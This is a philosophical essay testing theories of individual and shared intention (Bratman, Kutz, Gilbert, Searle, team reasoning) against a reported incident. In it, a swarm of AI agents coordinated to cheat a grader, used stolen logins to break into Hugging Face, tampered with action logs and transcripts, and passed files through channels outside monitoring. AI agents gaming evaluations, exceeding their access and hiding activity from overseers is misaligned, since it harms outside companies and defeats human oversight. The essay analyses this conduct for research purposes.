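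It is possible to look for intention without reading any reasoning at all. Cano Córdoba, Judson and colleagues (2023), in *Analyzing Intentional Behavior in Autonomous Agents under Uncertainty*, compare how an agent behaved with the best and worst ways of bringing about an event:

intention-quotient = (*P* − *P*min) / (*P*max − *P*min)

*P* is the probability of the event given what the agent does, and *P*max and *P*min are the highest and lowest probabilities it could have produced. If an agent could have made a collision anywhere from 20% to 80% likely and its driving made it 70% likely (invented figures), the quotient is (0.7 − 0.2) / (0.8 − 0.2), or about 0.83. The investigator sets the thresholds for treating the quotient as evidence of intent. When the gap between *P*max and *P*min is small, the agent had little influence, so its behaviour is weak evidence either way. Cano Córdoba and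 colleagues also vary the scenario, for example by making a pedestrian visible earlier, to collect more evidence.

The method was tried on simulated driving agents, where a computer can calculate the probabilities. Nobody has a comparable model of a message board with 1,200 agents. The quotient also cannot distinguish an aim from a side effect that always comes with it, since both have the same probabilities.

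### Whether a machine can intend anything

Some philosophers would reject all these tests because they think AI systems have no intentions to find. In *Conceptualizing Agency*, Zhang and Varshney base their case on Elizabeth Anscombe's *Intention*. On Anscombe's account, a person who acts intentionally knows what she is doing, and can answer the question "Why?", without having to observe herself. Zhang and Varshney add that people learn to give reasons, and give them, among others who can understand and challenge those reasons. AI systems can produce convincing explanations, but on this view they only simulate this exchange of reasons, because they are not conscious.

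The agents did produce something that looks much like that exchange. The agent that wanted to send the email gave its reasons, asked for objections, and changed its plan when it got one. Zhang and Varshney would call this simulation too. The disagreement therefore depends on whether giving a reason requires consciousness, which no transcript can settle.

The philosopher Daniel Dennett replies that a system has beliefs, desires and intentions if we can reliably predict its behaviour by treating it as having them, and that there is no further fact to look for. We predict a chess computer's next move by assuming that it wants to win, not by tracing its circuits. Likewise, someone who assumed that the agents wanted to see the grader's code could have predicted that many would drop other work when a way into Hugging Face appeared. In practice, nobody could have predicted that from the numbers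 inside the model.

One difficulty is that this makes intentions very easy to have. Congdon (2025), in *On and Contra Chalmers on LLM Interlocutors*, points out that ELIZA, a simple chatbot from the 1960s, could be said to "quasi-desire" to know more about the person typing. The term comes from Chalmers, who attributes quasi-beliefs and quasi-desires to language models while leaving open whether they have real ones. Congdon feels that ELIZA and a modern language model differ in kind, not degree, but prediction alone doesn't explain why.

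Behavioural tests also produce false positives. Ward and colleagues adapt their definition of intention for agents whose beliefs can't be observed. The tester guarantees an outcome and watches whether the agent changes its behaviour. Ward and colleagues prove that this test agrees with their main definition if the agent always adapts in the best way for its goals and changes course only when it gains by it. The test worked well on a program that had learned to play a video game in which the coin was always at the right-hand end. When researchers put the coin directly in front of the program, it still ran to the end, so it had not intended to get the coin.

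The test went wrong with GPT-4, OpenAI's 2023 model. GPT-4 translated a French recipe for the explosive C-4 when asked, but refused when the user added that he already knew how to make C-4. Because its behaviour changed once the user's knowledge was guaranteed, a naive reading of the test implies that it had translated the recipe to teach him to make a bomb. More likely, the added sentence made the request look dangerous.

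Dennett's criterion also doesn't determine how many agents there are. Someone could predict part of the attack from the habits of the model, part from the plans of each run, and perhaps part from the aims of the whole swarm. If being predictable in this way is enough for having intentions, the model, the runs and the swarm could all have them at once. An investigator who uses the criterion still needs a separate reason to treat the run as the agent, such as the fact that runs of the same model made opposite choices.

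An investigator can still report, without taking a side in this dispute, that an agent adopted a plan, followed it and adjusted it in response to obstacles.

### How people judge a robot's guilty mind

Judges and juries will bring their own intuitions to such a finding. Stuart and Kneer (2021), in *Guilty Artificial Minds*, tested these intuitions on 513 people in the United States. Each participant read one of twelve versions of a story in which "Jarvis" manages a farming company's potato fields and uses a new fertiliser that pollutes the groundwater. Jarvis was an employee, a subcontracting company or a robot that could make its own decisions. The versions also differed in whether Jarvis knew about the pollution, and in whether many people fell ill or nobody did because rain diluted the fertiliser.

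Participants rated, among other things, how wrong the action was, on a scale from 1 to 7. The kind of agent made no significant difference to these wrongness ratings overall, although Stuart and Kneer had expected participants to judge the human most harshly, the company less so and the robot least. The ratings depended mainly on whether Jarvis knew, and knowledge had much the same effect for all three kinds of agent. Whether anyone fell ill had only a small effect.

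People may therefore be quite ready to condemn what a machine does knowingly, whatever philosophers conclude about its mind. But judging an act wrong is different from finding intent or assigning blame. The participants also had an easier task than a jury would, because the story told them whether the robot knew. In the Hugging Face case, a jury would have to work out what the agents knew from their reasoning and conduct.

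## Testing for shared intention built from individual intentions

Many agents each intended to break into Hugging Face, but they may not have intended it together. *How to be minimalist about shared agency* (Salomone-Sehr, 2023) gives the example of two people who pick up plastic bottles on the same beach on the same day. Each wants the beach to be clean, but they have nothing to do with each other, so they share an aim without acting together. Reductive theories try to explain what else the two would have to intend, believe or know about each other to have a shared intention.

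### Bratman's conditions

Michael Bratman's theory begins with one person's plans. Someone who plans to visit her sister in Boston next month can leave open how she will get there from the airport. But she has to settle it in time, and she can't also plan to be in Paris at the same time. Bratman argues that when people's plans include one another in the right way, this ordinary pressure to keep their own plans complete and consistent is enough to make them cooperate.

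The list below combines the conditions in Bratman's *A Planning Theory of Acting Together* (2022) with a fuller set from his 2014 book, as set out in Ludwig's *Shared Agency in Modest Sociality* (2015). The example is again Ruth and Sam carrying a table through a doorway.

1. Each intends that the two of them move the table. Sam intends the whole result, not only that he lifts his end.
2. Each intends that they do it partly because of the other's intention. If Sam pushed so hard that Ruth had to stagger backward with the table, the two of them would move it, but her intention would play no part.
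3. Each intends that their detailed plans fit together and that they respond to each other along the way. If Ruth is heading for the garden and Sam secretly steers toward the garage, he doesn't intend this. They need not agree on every detail beforehand, but they must be willing to work out a clash.
4. Each will keep the intention only as long as the other does, other things being equal. The table is too heavy for one person, so if Ruth gives up, Sam will too. Each believes this, and also believes that they will succeed if both persist.
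5. All of this is common knowledge. Sam can see that Ruth is holding her end, she can see that he sees it, and so on.
6. Their shared intention leads them to move the table by responding to each other. When Ruth slows down for the step, Sam slows down.

Conditions 1 to 5 describe the shared intention, and condition 6 describes the action that carries it out.

Ruth and Sam can share an intention for different reasons. She may want room to dance, while he only wants to please her. Bratman allows for this, so agents could have shared an intention to attack Hugging Face while hoping to gain different things from it.

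Bratman claims that his conditions are sufficient for shared intention, but not that they are necessary. An investigator who finds all of them therefore has a strong case for shared intention, but a missing condition doesn't show that the agents acted separately.

### Accounts that ask for less

Ludwig agrees with Bratman that shared intention consists of individual intentions, but he argues that conditions 4 and 5 are not part of what makes it shared. If a list of conditions is sufficient for shared intention, it stays sufficient when we add that everyone wears an orange hat, but the hats are still not part of the explanation. He grants that conditions 4 and 5, unlike the hats, make the intentions more stable. People can also act together without responding to one another, as when a team of saboteurs agrees not to make contact during a mission to avoid being discovered. For Ludwig, the core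 of shared intention is that each member intends that they do it by way of one another's intentions and of plans that fit together.

It is harder to say how well the plans have to fit. Ludwig imagines Sue and Jake, who agree to paint half a house each. Jake misunderstands where to start, so their plans don't quite fit, but they still paint the house together. Ludwig also imagines two gangsters from rival families, each under orders to kidnap the other and take him to New York. Each knows what the other is planning, and their plans fit perfectly until they meet in a deserted lot, where each means to put the other in the trunk of his car. They don't share an intention to go to New York. Ludwig leaves open exactly where to draw the line between the two cases.

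Christopher Kutz drops more of Bratman's conditions. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Shared Agency*, he coined the term "participatory intention" for a person's intention to take part in what a group does. On his account, Sam only has to intend to lift his end as his part of moving the table. He needn't intend anything about how Ruth does hers, although they must have roughly the same joint act in mind. Kutz's account makes it easier to include reluctant participants, and he also uses it to explain how people become complicit in wrongs to which they contribute very little.

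In *Massively Shared Agency*, Shapiro (2011) argues that Bratman's theory fits only small groups of roughly equal people who are committed to the goal. Companies and conscript armies depend on people with authority, and many of their members don't care whether the company makes a profit or the army wins. In Shapiro's own account, it is enough that members accept their parts in a plan that someone has designed for the group.

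Salomone-Sehr takes this further with a case based on Shapiro's work. Every dancer in a ballet is vain, wishes the others weren't on stage, and would happily perform alone if they didn't turn up. Each dancer follows his or her own steps, and they still perform the ballet together because a choreographer designed the steps to fit. But none of them intends that they all perform it. Salomone-Sehr concludes that people can act together without sharing an intention, as long as they follow a common plan and the plan helps to explain why their actions fit. He thinks such a plan can emerge without a planner, through a process like natural selection that keeps some patterns of activity and discards others.

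Pacherie (2013), in *Intentional joint agency*, proposes a "lite" shared intention that requires less thinking about other people's minds. She builds on the economist Michael Bacharach's theory of team reasoning. Suppose that Ruth and Sam have lost each other in a shop and can't talk. Each gets 10 if both go to the front door, 1 if both go to the back door, and nothing if they go to different doors. If Ruth asks what she should do, she can't decide, because her best choice is whichever door Sam chooses and she doesn't know which that will be. If she asks what *they* should do, the answer is obviously the front door.

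A person who reasons like this has to see herself as part of a group, but she doesn't need to work out what Sam intends about her intentions. Pacherie argues that her account therefore applies to young children, who appear to act together well before they can reason about other people's intentions in that way. She adds that it also has limits, so people sometimes need other routes to shared intention.

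Some of the OpenAI agents reasoned in a similar way. Wijk and colleagues describe one that still had a very large budget when other agents urged it to end its run early to test the grader. It weighed what the team would learn against the chance of success it would give up, judged that this chance was already close to zero, and agreed.

### Versions for software agents

Computer scientists needed definitions precise enough to build into programs. Cohen and Levesque had defined an individual's intention as a persistent goal, and *Teamwork* (1991) extended that definition to groups. Two agents have a joint persistent goal if they mutually believe that the goal hasn't been achieved and that they both want it, and if they stay committed to it until they mutually believe that it is achieved, impossible or no longer relevant.

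The definition matters most when one agent learns something the other doesn't know. If Sam finds out that the doorway is too narrow for the table, he can stop trying to get it through, but he still has to tell Ruth. He wouldn't have to tell her if the goal were only his own.

Barbara Grosz and Sarit Kraus's SharedPlans theory, set out in *Collaborative Plans for Complex Group Action* (1996), covers groups whose plan is still incomplete. The members agree on the overall action and on at least some of the steps. For each step, a member or a smaller team intends to carry it out, and the others intend that it succeed, so they help where they can and avoid getting in the way. The others don't need to know exactly how their colleagues will do it.

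An investigator can look for both patterns in a transcript. On 13 July, one agent found that a stolen Hugging Face login had stopped working. It reasoned that it didn't need to read the board any more but should still tell the others, and it posted that this line of attack was no longer viable. The agent that had organised much of the cheating also told those it sent to explore Hugging Face's network to report negative results. Agents with a joint persistent goal would be expected to act this way, but agents that had learned in training to report their progress might do the same without one.

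Troquard (2025), in *A Simple Logic of Cohesive Group Agency*, starts from acts of help instead of states of mind. In his notation, agent *i* successfully helps agent *j* to achieve a result *φ* when

*E*ᵢ(*A*ⱼ*φ* → *φ*) and *A*ⱼ*φ*

*E* means "brings about" and *A* means "tries to bring about". So *j* tries to achieve the result, and *i* makes sure that if *j* tries, the result follows. A group achieves something together when its members help one another in a suitable pattern, as when three people lift a piano and each helps the other two. This definition could show which of the 700 agents formed a working group, for example by linking one that posted a login with one that used it. But Troquard doesn't require the group to be aware of a common goal, so his logic can't show that the members intended the result.

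### Objections and replies

One objection is that the analysis is circular, because defining a shared intention in terms of intentions to do something together appears to rely on the idea it should explain. Bratman replies that he uses such phrases in a thin sense that doesn't imply cooperation. As Shapiro points out, "we cooked dinner yesterday" can be true of two neighbours who each cooked their own. Condition 1 concerns moving the table in this thin sense, and the other conditions add the cooperation.

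Kutz has more trouble with the objection. If Sam's part is only to lift one end, he can intend to do his part while planning to trip Ruth, but if his part is a share in a cooperative activity, the definition is circular again. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests a reply based on team reasoning, where we would identify Sam's intention by the reasoning that led him to it. But it isn't clear that this would commit him to the whole activity. John Searle goes further and denies that ordinary individual intentions can ever add up to cooperation. The circularity matters less if we want to know what shared intentions consist of than if we want to define the concept.

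The philosopher David Velleman raised another difficulty. Intending something means settling that it will happen, but Ruth can't settle whether she and Sam move the table, because Sam also has a say. If she could settle it alone, the activity would hardly be shared. Bratman replies that people can intend things that depend on more than themselves if they can predict the rest. Someone can intend to sunbathe this afternoon if she has good reason to expect sun. Condition 4 gives Ruth good reason to expect Sam's help, because he will keep his intention as long as she keeps hers.

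Some philosophers doubt that people are really acting together if they only predict what their partners will do and plan around it, as they would with the weather. Velleman's solution is that each person intends to do the joint act on condition that the other intends likewise. But if Ruth is waiting for Sam to commit and he is waiting for her, it is as reasonable for both to do nothing as to act. Kutz avoids this difficulty because each of his participants decides only their own part.

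Whether an agent could predict its peers' conduct depended on when it joined. When PHASEONE10841 asked on 9 July whether anyone had Hugging Face login details, it had little reason to expect that hundreds of agents would attack the company. An agent that reached the board at noon on 11 July could see that they were already doing so.

Common knowledge is a further problem because each agent must know the others' intentions, know that the others know them, and so on without end. In a swarm of 700, even the first step would require each agent to know the intentions of 699 others, or 700 × 699 = 489,300 separate pieces of knowledge. Bratman acknowledges that larger groups complicate his theory and sets them aside.

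In his 2022 version of the condition, Bratman asks only that each participant be able to find out about the others' attitudes from evidence, and that this be true "to a large extent". A public message board makes that possible. An agent doesn't need separate information about each of its 699 peers if it knows what the plan is, that anyone on the board can read it, and that the others know this too. Ludwig would drop the condition altogether.

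Bratman also answers the charge that his theory is too complicated for limited minds by saying that the intentions in conditions 2 and 3 can be implicit. Ruth may think only "we're moving the table", as long as she is disposed to adjust to Sam and would be annoyed with herself if she got in his way. Kaufmann (2026), in *Evolutionarily primitive social entities*, argues that even chimpanzees can meet Bratman's standard. She studies reports of group hunts in the Taï Forest in Ivory Coast, where a chimpanzee may anticipate its role in driving prey toward another chimpanzee. She thinks the hunters have individual intentions with plans that fit together, although they have no language. She concedes that this is controversial, because they might just be chasing the same prey at the same time.

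Language models are less likely than chimpanzees or small children to fail a test for shared intention for lack of sophistication. The OpenAI agents, for example, wrote at length about what their peers knew, planned and expected of them.

### Cheating the test or attacking Hugging Face

Before applying any of these tests, an investigator has to say which intention the agents are thought to have shared. They might have shared an intention to cheat the test, to break into Hugging Face, or both.

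The table lists all the motives in the AI-labelled sample of 100 agents from Wijk and colleagues. These agents joined the attack in its busiest hour, around 8 to 9 UTC on 11 July, and each could have several motives.

| Motive | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer (the grader), its code or direct access to it | 97 |
| Solutions to their tasks, or other agents' transcripts | 89 |
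| Shared infrastructure or login details more generally | 66 |
| Opportunistic exploration | 44 |
| An assignment from another agent, or a division of labour | 25 |
| Resetting the program they had to break | 25 |
| Helping peers or the collective | 21 |

The 97 agents that wanted information about the scorer had a common goal, but that alone doesn't show a shared intention, since the people cleaning the beach had a common goal too. The agents that followed an assignment or wanted to help their peers are better evidence of a shared intention, because they took other agents' plans or interests into account. The labels overlap, so between 25 and 46 of the 100 agents had at least one of those two motives.

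That doesn't mean the others were acting alone, because agents with purely selfish motives can still share an intention. The sample also comes from early in the attack. JAN183411 ran its first commands on Hugging Face's servers about eight hours later, and only then became one of the attack's main coordinators. A sample from that evening might have contained many more agents on assignment.

The case for a shared intention to cheat the test is stronger, and it rests on what the agents did as well as on their motives. From 9 July, agents with different tasks worked on methods that would help all of them. An agent called 49903 proposed leaving behind a script that would send information about the scorer to the board when the scorer began checking an agent's work. The agent would have stopped running by then, so it had nothing to gain, and a faulty script could make it fail. Several agents nearing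 the end of their budgets tried it anyway. One, URI23816B, seems to have received suggestions or files from a dozen or more others, and its script revealed the beginning of the command that ran the scorer. When 49903's turn came, it decided the risk was too great and deleted its script.

Other agents were trying to replace one of the test's target programs with an easier version. The agent in charge of the replacement file fell silent, and the file disappeared. Another agent had a copy but hesitated to upload it, because only the first agent was supposed to do so. It looked at how the group had handled an earlier case, announced a countdown, and uploaded the copy when nobody objected. The first agent later returned, thanked it and agreed to hold off making changes itself. These agents adjusted their plans to one another much as Ruth and Sam do.

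The motives therefore suggest that the agents' common goal was to cheat the test and that the attack was a means to it. People who share a goal can also share an intention to take a particular step toward it, but that needs its own evidence, since an agent could help with the cheating without joining the attack. Under any reductive test, the agents could share an intention to damage Hugging Face only if individual agents intended to damage it, and the evidence for that is weak.

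### The attack under Bratman's and Kutz's tests

The table applies both tests to the break-in, using evidence from Wijk and colleagues. Some of the evidence about coordination comes from other projects on the same board and is labeled as such in the table.

| Condition | Evidence for | Evidence against |
|---|---|---|
| Bratman 1: each intends that they break in | Hundreds of agents dropped other work to join, and many took on separate lanes | Some may have intended only to get in themselves, and 44 of the 100 were exploring opportunistically |
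| Bratman 2: by way of one another's intentions | Agents posted logins and methods for others to use, and one set up a place on the board to organise the work | One agent considered keeping its method to itself until it had read what it wanted, partly to "avoid swarm" |
| Bratman 3: with plans that fit | Coordinators divided up the lanes, and an agent gave up its plan to email a dataset's owner when another vetoed it | On another occasion, an agent gave the board about 40 seconds to veto a risky proposal and then went ahead |
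| Bratman 4: each persists only if the others do | One agent gave its peers' participation as a reason to continue | Some agents were still trying to use Hugging Face logins after the main coordinators had stopped on 12 July |
| Bratman 5: common knowledge | Any agent on the board could read the plans and see that others were reading them | Agents arrived at different times, and by 13 July some were signing messages because others could post under their names |
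| Bratman 6: they act by responding to one another | Agents reproduced one another's methods and moved on to the next step when one succeeded | Agents sometimes ignored requests to hold off, and on the board generally this led to conflicts |
| Kutz: each intends to do its part | 25 of the 100 were following an assignment or a division of labour | An agent that used a posted login for its own purposes need not have seen this as its part in anything |
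| Kutz: they have the same joint act in mind | Agents discussed the attack on one board, and 97 of the 100 wanted information about the scorer | Wanting the same information is not the same as having a joint act in mind |

JAN183411, LILY and the agents that took lanes from them come closest to passing Bratman's test. Their weakest point is condition 4. The agents that carried on after 12 July may not have known that the coordinators had stopped, so their persistence doesn't prove they would have gone on alone. Ludwig doesn't require condition 4, and on his account the case for a shared intention among these agents is fairly strong.

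Kutz's test covers more agents. An agent that accepted an assignment could pass even if it never thought about how the rest of the attack would go. The evidence doesn't support either finding for the 700 as a whole. The 700 include agents that only searched for exposed logins, and an investigator would have to show that these agents meant their searches to contribute to the attack.

### How the tests can go wrong

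The word "we" is weak evidence of shared intention, because the agents often used it when they meant only themselves. After seeing a flag it was not supposed to have, one agent wrote, "We just poisoned ourselves", meaning that the scorer might now disqualify it. The agent that weighed its own lost chance against the benefit to the team also called itself "we". Counting every "we" as a reference to the group would lead an investigator to find shared intentions almost everywhere. It is better to look for words such as "team", "peers" or "collective", and then to check what the agent did.

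Copies of one model can also produce a false positive. Salomone-Sehr, crediting an anonymous referee, describes two people who each happen to intend that they both jump at the same moment under a shared plan. On Ludwig's account they share an intention, though they have never communicated. Such a coincidence would be rare among people but not among copies of one model, which could even correctly expect one another to have the same plan. To rule this out, an investigator can check whether an agent's plan changed after it read the board, and compare that plan with those of copies that had the same task but never found the board.

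The AI that summarised the transcripts may also have made the agents look more organised than they were, as Wijk and colleagues feared.

Missing records can lead an investigator to conclude wrongly that agents had no shared intention. Some agents exchanged files through an outside service or through Hugging Face datasets, so an investigator who read only the main board could miss part of a common plan. OpenAI estimates that the main board held at least 95% of the agents' unsanctioned communication through the internal software service, but that figure excludes what they sent by other routes. Agents had also altered some of the transcripts.

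An investigator can also wrongly conclude that there was no shared intention by testing the wrong group. If the question is whether all 700 agents shared an intention, the few that were only looking around could make the answer no, even if a hundred others had planned every step together. It makes more sense to start with agents that exchanged messages about a particular task, such as getting into one server, and add others only if evidence shows that they knew of the plan and took part in it.

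The hardest agents to classify are those that did what a peer told them. OpenAI had trained its models to work with other agents, so some may have carried out assignments without caring whether the attack succeeded. They would fail Bratman's test, just as the vain dancers would. But if a coordinator had fitted their assignments together, they could still have been acting together, and the coordinator might be the only agent that intended the attack as a whole.

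## Testing for a "we" that individual intentions miss

Defenders of non-reductive theories would say that Bratman's test misses something when it excludes agents that did their part without caring about the result. On their view, people who act together think as a "we", or owe one another something, and this can't be reduced to each person's own plans. An investigator who takes this view seriously needs more evidence, such as what the agents promised, whom they thought they answered to, and how they reacted when one of them let the others down.

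### Searle's two groups of graduates

In *Collective Intentions and Actions* (1990), John Searle imagines a class of business graduates who have all learned Adam Smith's theory of the invisible hand, which holds that people help society by pursuing their own interests. Each sets out to get rich as his way of helping humanity and knows that the others are doing the same, but they have no agreement. In another version, the graduates meet on graduation day and make a pact to help humanity by each getting rich. Both groups behave the same way, but Searle thinks that only the graduates with the pact are acting together.

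Searle was criticizing an analysis that Raimo Tuomela and Kaarlo Miller published in 1988. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, they held that a member of a group intends to act with the others if she intends to do her part, believes that the conditions for success hold, and believes that the members mutually believe this. The graduates without a pact seem to meet these conditions. Searle argued that the analysis leaves out cooperation, and that including cooperation in each graduate's part would make it circular. He concluded that "we intend" is a basic kind of intention. For example, a football player thinks "we are executing a pass play" and, from that, forms the intention to block an opponent as his part in the play.

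The graduates are a weaker objection to Bratman. A graduate without a pact needn't intend that his plans fit with anyone else's, and he may hope to put a classmate out of business. He therefore fails Bratman's third condition, which is the right result. The example shows that doing one's part and having the right beliefs about others is not enough for shared intention, but it leaves open whether a richer set of individual intentions would be.

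Searle's we-intentions exist in individual minds, and a person can have one by mistake. Someone who thinks he is helping you push your stalled car can intend that "we" push it, even if you are only stretching your calves against it. So an investigator who finds a we-intention in one agent still has to show that others shared it.

Matching we-intentions may not be enough either. In *Foundations of Social Reality in Collective Intentional Behavior*, Ludwig (2007) imagines inmates of three widely separated institutions who each dream that an angel has ordered them to help blow up the Golden Gate Bridge with unknown partners. They escape, plant their explosives without ever meeting, and happen to set them off at the same time. Each has the we-intention, and together they destroy the bridge, but they don't intentionally do it together. Copies of one model could likewise bring about an outcome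 through matching we-intentions without intentionally acting together, and their intentions could match without a coincidence like the dreams.

### Gilbert's joint commitment

Margaret Gilbert starts with an example in which Jack and Sue are out walking together, and Jack goes so fast that Sue can't keep up. Sue is entitled to rebuke him, but a stranger who also wants him to slow down is not. Gilbert infers that Jack owes it to Sue in particular to walk at a pace that suits them both.

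She traces this debt to a joint commitment. Each person openly shows that they are ready to commit with the others to doing something "as a body", and once everyone has done so, the commitment binds them all. They don't need a formal agreement. If Jack had decided on his own to take a walk, he could change his mind. But he and Sue made the commitment together, so it takes both of them to cancel it. If Jack turns for home without a word, he violates the commitment without ending it, and Sue can still complain. She can also release him from it, which the stranger can't do.

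On Gilbert's account, a party to a joint commitment doesn't need a matching personal intention. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that, in her view, people can be jointly committed to believing something as a body even if none of them personally believes it. She also holds that the obligations of a joint commitment bind someone whose partners coerced him into joining. Her account therefore suits reluctant or indifferent members of a swarm much better than Bratman's does.

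Critics reply that showing one another that we are ready is already something we do together, so the account may presuppose what it explains. The rule that no one may leave alone also seems too strong for two colleagues who fall into step on the way to a lecture, and stranger still in a large group, where one person could hold everyone else to the commitment. It also has an odd result in a swarm where many agents stopped running on 12 July, because the rest could not have asked them for a release. Abraham Roth has proposed a weaker version, in which the parties owe one another their commitments but each can withdraw alone.

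### The we-mode and the Hi-Lo game

Tuomela's later work distinguishes two ways of having an intention. A tennis club member who repairs the court because he wants to play on it intends the repair in the "I-mode", as a private person, although it helps the club. If he repairs the court because the club has decided to, and he regards that decision as binding on him as a member, he intends it in the "we-mode". Tuomela requires the other members to have matching we-intentions, so the man who pushes the car alone has no we-intention. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Tuomela denies that the we-mode reduces to the I-mode, but unlike Searle he explains the we-mode by its role in a person's thinking.

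Bacharach's theory of team reasoning, which the economist Robert Sugden and the philosopher Natalie Gold also developed, gives the best evidence that the two modes differ in more than name. It starts from a game called Hi-Lo, in which two players choose without communicating. Ruth and Sam's choice of door was an example.

| | Other player chooses High | Other player chooses Low |
|---|---|---|
| You choose High | 2 each | 0 each |
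| You choose Low | 0 each | 1 each |

Let *p* be the probability that the other player chooses High. Then High is worth 2*p* to you on average and Low is worth 1 − *p*, so High is better if *p* is more than 1/3. But to estimate *p* you have to guess what the other player expects you to do, and the other player has to guess what you expect them to do.

If each player expects the other to choose High, both choose High, and neither would gain by switching alone. The same is true of Low, where switching alone would cut a player's payoff from 1 to 0. Game theorists call such a stable pair of choices a Nash equilibrium. Hi-Lo also has a third equilibrium, in which each player chooses High one time in three and gets 2/3 on average. The rule "make the best reply to what you expect" allows all three outcomes, so it doesn't explain why High is obviously the sensible choice.

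Caring about each other doesn't help the players. Suppose each wants the largest combined payoff. The totals are 4 for two Highs, 2 for two Lows and 0 for a mismatch, so Low is still the best reply to Low.

A team reasoner instead compares the possible pairs of choices, as Ruth could with the two doors, and does her part in the best pair by choosing High. She needs some confidence that the other player is also reasoning as a team member, but she doesn't have to predict a choice that depends on what the other player expects her to do. A defender of individual reasoning could add a rule that rational players expect each other to pick whichever equilibrium is better for both. That rule gives the right answer, but it needs its own justification.

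For Gold and Sugden, an intention is collective if a person reached it by team reasoning. An investigator therefore has to look at how an agent made its decision, because the choice alone proves little. *Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models* (Aharon, La Malfa and colleagues, 2026) reports how often two players gave the same answer to questions with several equally good answers. When told only to pick an answer, with no mention of another player, the language models in the main analysis matched one another more often than people did. Models of the same family did especially well because their answers varied less. One model, after long deliberation, often took the first option in a list that the researchers had shuffled. Copies of a model can therefore coordinate without any "we" in their reasoning.

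Some evidence also suggests that models that reason more think less like a team. *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models* (2025) compared models in six economic games and found that those designed to reason at length cooperated less and put their individual interest first. Among the OpenAI agents, by contrast, Wijk and colleagues noticed none trying to live off the others' work, and found that explicit trades of favours were rare. Agents often joined a project without working out whether it would help them. One wrote, "Maybe we should join reset orchestration lane." This resembles team reasoning, but it could also be a trained habit of joining in.

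### The agent that promised

The best case for testing these accounts is KAM1196A, the agent that hesitated over its promise to run an experiment for the others. It had promised to take down the program it was supposed to break, so that they could learn whether a replacement they had prepared would load. If the replacement did not load, the agent would have nothing left to break. When it agreed, it noted that the coordinator was counting on a sacrifice and added, "We should obey collective."

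KAM1196A later tried to delay by two hours. An agent called ARVO36861B urged it to go ahead, arguing that KAM1196A had already lost its own score by seeing a flag it should not have seen, while the result would save hundreds. The message ended with "Please honor commit". KAM1196A reasoned that its gut was against throwing away its remaining budget, "Yet continuity and fairness says go". It added that the result had "high value to many" and that its own mistake had lowered the value of its run. It concluded, "Rational expected aggregate: sacrifice", and then, "We'll honor."

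Wijk and colleagues pieced ARVO36861B's message together from two parts. They could not confirm that KAM1196A ran the experiment, so it would help to know whether KAM1196A was still active after the message was sent. On the morning of 11 July, KAM1196A was developing a way to tamper with the log of its actions. The message urging it on is marked 09:42 but has no date, so the published evidence doesn't show which came first.

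Gilbert's account fits this exchange well. KAM1196A had openly said it was ready, ARVO36861B acted as if it had the standing to hold KAM1196A to that, and KAM1196A took the demand seriously and gave fairness as a reason. Still, "obey" suggests an order more than a promise, and an agent can obey a group without having made a joint commitment with it.

"We should obey collective" is also the best evidence for Tuomela's we-mode, because the agent treated what the group wanted as a reason to act. A lone altruist could also calculate the "aggregate", even though it looks like team reasoning. Someone who gives a kidney to a stranger because he will benefit more than she will lose doesn't form a team with him by doing so.

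The evidence for a Searlean we-intention is the weakest. "We'll honor" sounds like one, but the "we" probably refers to a single agent, which had called its own mistake "our firstflag error" a sentence earlier.

### Commitment, imitation or calculation

KAM1196A may have taken part in the experiment partly because it had little to lose, but it must also have had another reason, such as the promise, concern for its peers, or a habit of doing what other agents ask. Suppose it gave itself a 5% chance of passing and valued a pass at 1 (both figures are invented). It would then lose only 0.05 in expected value by taking part, but an agent that cared only about its own task would still refuse, because it had nothing to gain.

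KAM1196A also falsely believed that its score was lost. It could have passed by submitting the flag it had seen, because OpenAI was not running the check that the agents feared. This affects how much KAM1196A stood to lose, but not what it intended, which depends on what it believed.

An investigator could tell these explanations apart by rerunning the episode, changing one thing at a time. They would have to use GPT-5.6 Sol, although the agent was probably a copy of HPIM.

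| Change | What to expect from an agent that only calculates | What to expect from an agent with a commitment |
|---|---|---|
| It learns that it can still pass its own task | It drops out if the total no longer favours the experiment | It goes ahead, or asks the others to release it |
| It never made a promise, but its prospects are the same | It runs the experiment just as often | It runs the experiment less often |
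| The others release it, though the result would still help them | It runs the experiment anyway | It no longer treats the promise as a reason |
| An outsider tells it to keep its word | It gives the demand no weight unless it changes the total | It gives the demand less weight than one from a party to the promise |

Imitation is harder to rule out. Language models learn from human writing, which is full of people asking each other to keep their word and agreeing to do so, and an agent could produce "We'll honor" from the pattern alone. But children also learn to promise by copying adults, so the origin of the habit doesn't settle whether a promise is genuine. It is more useful to ask whether the words change what the agent does. If agents that say "We'll honor" behave in these tests exactly like agents that never promised, the words expressed no commitment.

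The July transcripts contain some evidence that the agents' words did matter. Agent 53927 accepted a test that might crash it irrecoverably and told the board it would report back, and its transcript ends right after the test. Another agent decided to keep to a request to hold off, even though it had noticed many others ignoring it. One whose own request had been ignored was angry that someone had overwritten a shared file, and it planned to undo the change and post a veto. Agents that accidentally set off false alarms apologised to the board.

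On the other hand, in the reasoning that Wijk and colleagues quote, agent 49903 weighed percentages when deciding to delete its script for spying on the scorer and never mentioned letting anyone down. The agent may not have promised anything, so it needn't count as a defector on Gilbert's account. But the case shows that the agents didn't always treat taking part in a common project as something they owed one another.

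### The reductive replies

Bratman accepts that people who share an intention usually have obligations to one another, but he denies that these obligations are part of sharing an intention. He explains them by a general moral principle from the philosopher T. M. Scanlon, that we should live up to expectations we have deliberately created in others. KAM1196A had led the others to expect the experiment, so the principle would explain, without requiring a joint commitment, why "fairness" mattered to it.

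Bratman argues that people can share an intention without having obligations to each other. He imagines a pillager and a lazy plunderer who raid a village together, and the plunderer slacks off in the search for loot. The plunderer can't have an obligation to search harder, because nobody can have an obligation to do something so wrong, yet the two men clearly share an intention. Gilbert answers that the plunderer does have an obligation to his partner, but not a moral one.

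The OpenAI agents were in much the same position as the plunderer. KAM1196A had promised to help cheat a test, and agents that took on parts of the attack had agreed to help break into a company. On Bratman's view, an investigator can find that they shared an intention without deciding whether they owed one another anything. On Gilbert's view, their obligations to one another are part of the evidence, and these exist even though the agents should never have taken them on. It is hard to say what a non-moral obligation amounts to, but criminals do complain about partners who let them down, and the complaint makes sense to both sides.

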